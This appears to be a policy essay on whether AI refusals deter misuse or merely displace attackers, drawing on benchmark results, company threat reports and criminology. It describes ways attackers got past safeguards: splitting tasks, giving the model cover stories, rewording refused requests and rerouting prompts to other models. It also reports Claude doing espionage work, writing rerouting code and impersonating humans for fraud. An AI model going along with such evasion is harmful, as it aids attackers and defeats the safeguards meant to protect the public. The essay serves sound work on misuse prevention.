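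Success rates depend on the attacker's skill. A beginner who can make splitting work only 10% of the time will switch to the open-weight model, which works 30% of the time, so refusals lower the beginner's success rate by 60 percentage points. They lower it by only 20 points for an expert who succeeds at splitting 70% of the time. Refusals should therefore protect best against casual and unskilled attackers.

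That protection weakens when skilled people share their methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It notes that public hacking software now gives anyone much of the scaffolding that a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025. Once somebody has automated a route, others need less effort to use it, so fewer of them give up.

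### GPT-4o and GPT-5

In the covert-misuse benchmark by Brown and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 42.0% of dangerous biology questions correctly when asked directly, and GPT-5 answered 1.3%, a fall of about 41 points. Splitting the questions was the best attack on both models, and its success rate fell from 74.0% to 50.6%. That is about 23 points, only a little over half the fall for direct questions.

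These figures don't show attackers moving. An attacker who always takes the best route would have split the questions for GPT-4o too, so GPT-5's refusals of whole questions made no difference to them. The 23-point fall must have another cause. It probably happened largely because GPT-5 also refused to answer many of the parts.

Someone who asked GPT-4o directly because it was easy would have to change their approach with GPT-5. If they gave up when GPT-5 refused, their success rate would fall from 42% to about 1%. If they learned to split questions instead, it would rise to about 51%. Refusals could therefore push a lazy attacker towards a better method, though splitting would have worked even better on GPT-4o.

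Open-weight models reduce the gain further. By itself, Qwen3-235B scored 73% on the same questions, so an attacker able to run it would have lost about one point when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 couldn't prove displacement, because the models differ in ability and training data as well as in how often they refuse. A more capable model may give more useful answers to harmless-looking questions, which would hide some of the benefit of better safeguards. Like other red-teaming, the benchmark also can't measure what a real person does after a refusal.

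### Incidents with no recorded refusal

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators also lied to the model about who they were and what the work was for.

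Anthropic doesn't mention an earlier refusal that led the group to work this way. The operators may have expected refusals and planned around them, which would be displacement that leaves no record. But any program that runs several agents has to divide the work between them, so the group might have built a similar system for a model that never refused. The lies are better evidence that the group was trying to avoid refusals, since it wouldn't have needed a cover story for a model without safeguards.

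In January 2025, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Brown and colleagues cite the case as an example of a split task because he reportedly asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. Their account doesn't say that ChatGPT refused any of his requests. He may have asked only what he wanted to know, without trying to hide a larger plan. On this evidence, the case fits a gap in coverage better than an attacker displaced by restrictions.

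Some operations had no restriction to work around, because they needed nothing that a model would normally refuse. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users during two weeks in April 2026. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio defrauded its customers by telling them they were talking to humans, which Anthropic found could not be seen from inside any single conversation.

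### What attackers did after a refusal

Other users in the same report met a refusal or a block and carried on:

| User | Refusal or block | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operator of a propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic | Claude refused to name real people as militants | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Claude refused several requests | Negotiated milder wording and kept building |
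| Chinese police academy student | Claude refused to produce a report for suppressing dissent | Asked again and got guidance naming ten people to control |
| Iranian malware developer | Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests | Split the work into smaller sessions, where safeguards were less consistent |
| Operator of an AI platform for life scientists | Anthropic's filters blocked sensitive biology requests | Sent such requests to a competitor's model |
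| Z.AI, the Chinese developer of GLM | Safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, hampered its attempt to copy hacking skills | Switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model |

The first three stayed with Claude and changed the request. The refusal did little more than delay the police academy student. The refusal in the Central African Republic case may have achieved more, because the operator had wanted to provoke security forces into acting against the people named. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described a similar case, in which Gemini refused a request from a user linked to China, then helped when the user presented it as part of an exercise.

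Splitting a task into separate requests can take an attacker more work than rewording a single request. In a case involving a Russian-speaking criminal group, OpenAI found that its model refused direct requests for malicious code, so the operator mostly asked for building blocks instead and then had to put them together. OpenAI (2025) takes cases like this as a sign of progress, since its models consistently refused openly malicious requests and it found no evidence that they had given attackers new offensive abilities. The refusals may have both pushed the operator towards split tasks and limited how much the model helped.

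The clearest case of displacement between models is the life-science platform, which rerouted prompts that Claude would normally reject to models with looser safeguards. It served dozens of researchers, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and went on to improve the rerouting. Before each release, the platform had to pass an automatic test that checked whether it rerouted such prompts. Claude had written much of the rerouting software, after the developer presented the job as a way to fix excessive refusals. Anthropic does not allege that the researchers intended harm.

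Moving to another model took researchers on this platform almost no effort, because one developer had automated the switch for all of them. They didn't need to understand refusals or know that another model was answering.

Z.AI's switch is also strong evidence because Anthropic reports the motive. Employees chose the other models specifically because they thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the replacement data was, so we don't know how much Fable's safeguards helped in this case.

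Another case suggests that a good safeguard can limit the help an attacker gets even when it doesn't stop them. A researcher planning risky work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic credits its filters on stronger models with confining the work to these two, and judges that they gave mainly clerical help. In the best-route model, the safeguard's benefit is the difference between that help and what a stronger model would have provided. However, Anthropic doesn't describe a blocked attempt to use a stronger model, and the only change of model it reports came when it retired Sonnet 4.

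A refusal may also fail to stop an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had started without its help. The wider effort had at least hundreds of staff and ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. The campaign's planners could have used one of these models or written the plan themselves, but OpenAI doesn't say which.

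### Who is missing from the threat reports

Reports like these seldom include attackers who give up after a refusal. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical, and a person who asks one forbidden question and leaves is not notable, so the cases probably exaggerate how often people persist. But a company also loses sight of anyone who moves to a downloaded model, so it will miss some displacement. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many people met a refusal.

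*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking over one year. About 80% had misused Claude Code. Refusals in chat may have driven attackers to Claude Code, or they may have chosen it because it is better at programming.

Users of the agent and people who used only chat received statistically indistinguishable risk scores. If refusals had driven the most serious attackers out of chat, the agent's users should have scored higher. This is weak evidence against displacement, because the researchers did not record earlier refusals and selected accounts they could describe in detail. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

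### What happens when cities stop crime in one place

Criminologists have studied displacement, the possibility that a lock or camera might send a thief elsewhere, for decades. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder. They found displacement in 26% of the comparisons they examined, and a fall in crime beyond the places or offences that the measure targeted in 27%. Where they could estimate the overall effect, the crime that moved was usually less than the crime prevented. An earlier review by Hesseling (1994) found some displacement in 33 of 55 studies but complete displacement in none.

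A small obstacle can have a large effect. In 1980, West German police began to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet, which made it risky to steal a motorcycle on impulse because few thieves happened to be carrying one. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) reported that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts fell. Even if every additional car theft replaced a motorcycle theft, that would account for only about 6% of the drop.

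Some people who misuse AI are probably like these thieves, asking because it is easy and stopping when refused. This is the best reason to doubt that people take every blocked request elsewhere.

The comparison is weaker for organised attackers. A programmer can switch AI models by changing a setting, whereas a motorcycle thief needs different skills to steal a car. Most studies of crime looked for displacement to nearby streets, where researchers could detect it in police records, but an AI user can move to a model anywhere in the world. The state-backed groups in the threat reports also have staff and long-term goals, so they are unlikely to give up when they first meet an obstacle.

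Averages are also less reassuring when one success could be catastrophic. A city is much better off if a measure prevents nine thefts in ten, but a safeguard that deters nine of ten people seeking a biological weapon may prevent very little harm if the tenth is the only one with the skill to make it.

### Is safety a property of a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers are wrong to look for safety mainly in the model. Whether an output is harmful depends on how someone uses it, so they think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. In their phishing example, the malicious part is on a linked web page that the model never reads, but an email provider can check the link and see that the same message went to thousands of people.

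Anthropic has found much the same problem in biology. Its filters, designed to keep novices from making known weapons, let through research on venoms and toxins that could lead to either painkillers or poisons. The company accepts that in such dual-use fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It concludes that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. The decision would then depend partly on who is asking as well as on what the answer contains, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would suggest.

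The best reply to them is that some harms have no downstream defender. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and avoid the legal requirement for a court order. An email provider has reason to stop phishing, but the organisation that would run this system wanted it. The system used other AI models on local computers, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but couldn't switch the system off. A refusal to write the code might have been the only obstacle Anthropic could have provided.

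Refusing correctly would have been difficult because much of the work was ordinary software engineering. In a separate Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for the surveillance tools. A model may have to infer a database's purpose from the user's description, and users can leave out what the database is for.

AI companies mostly respond by adding layers of defence. Guru and colleagues describe filters that immediately block prohibited hacking requests, a verification programme for security professionals, and detection methods aimed at agents that carry out many steps without supervision. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the misses are independent, only 0.1% of those requests get past all three.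 But if an attacker splits a task into parts that each look harmless, all three may miss it for the same reason.

Another layer of defense should therefore use information that the existing layers don't. In the espionage campaign, each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually led to detection. Account bans can also displace attackers. When Anthropic banned thousands of fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set and the campaign continued, although bans still raise an attacker's costs.

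Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no refusal score can guarantee that a model is safe in every setting. But refusals can still reduce harm by closing the easiest route to it, even when other routes remain open.

### False assurance

Good chat scores could still lead to harm if people treat them as a measure of total risk and remove other safeguards. Suppose a travel firm's agent receives 1,000 requests a year for forbidden bookings. Without refusal training, it attempts 900 of them, and an employee who checks every purchase stops 95%, so 45 go through. Training reduces the attempts to 100. If the firm keeps the employee's check, only 5 bookings go through. If it drops the check because of the improvement, all 100 go through, more than twice as many as before the training.

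The firm would misjudge its risk even though the refusal score was accurate. Claude made the same mistake in the GAP benchmark run where it left the decision to access controls.

Scores can also become misleading after a model's release. Companies usually test models one at a time, but a new open-weight model may help attackers do more harm with an older model's harmless answers. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in combination for as long as they remain in use.

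There is a reasonable case against worrying too much about false assurance. Developers increasingly test actions as well as words, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and a firm that removes human checks may be doing so to save money, regardless of refusal scores. The threat reports describe deliberate misuse, so they are little help in finding firms that became careless. To test the worry directly, researchers could give security staff the same description of an agent, show half of them its excellent chat refusal score, and compare the permissions each group would grant.
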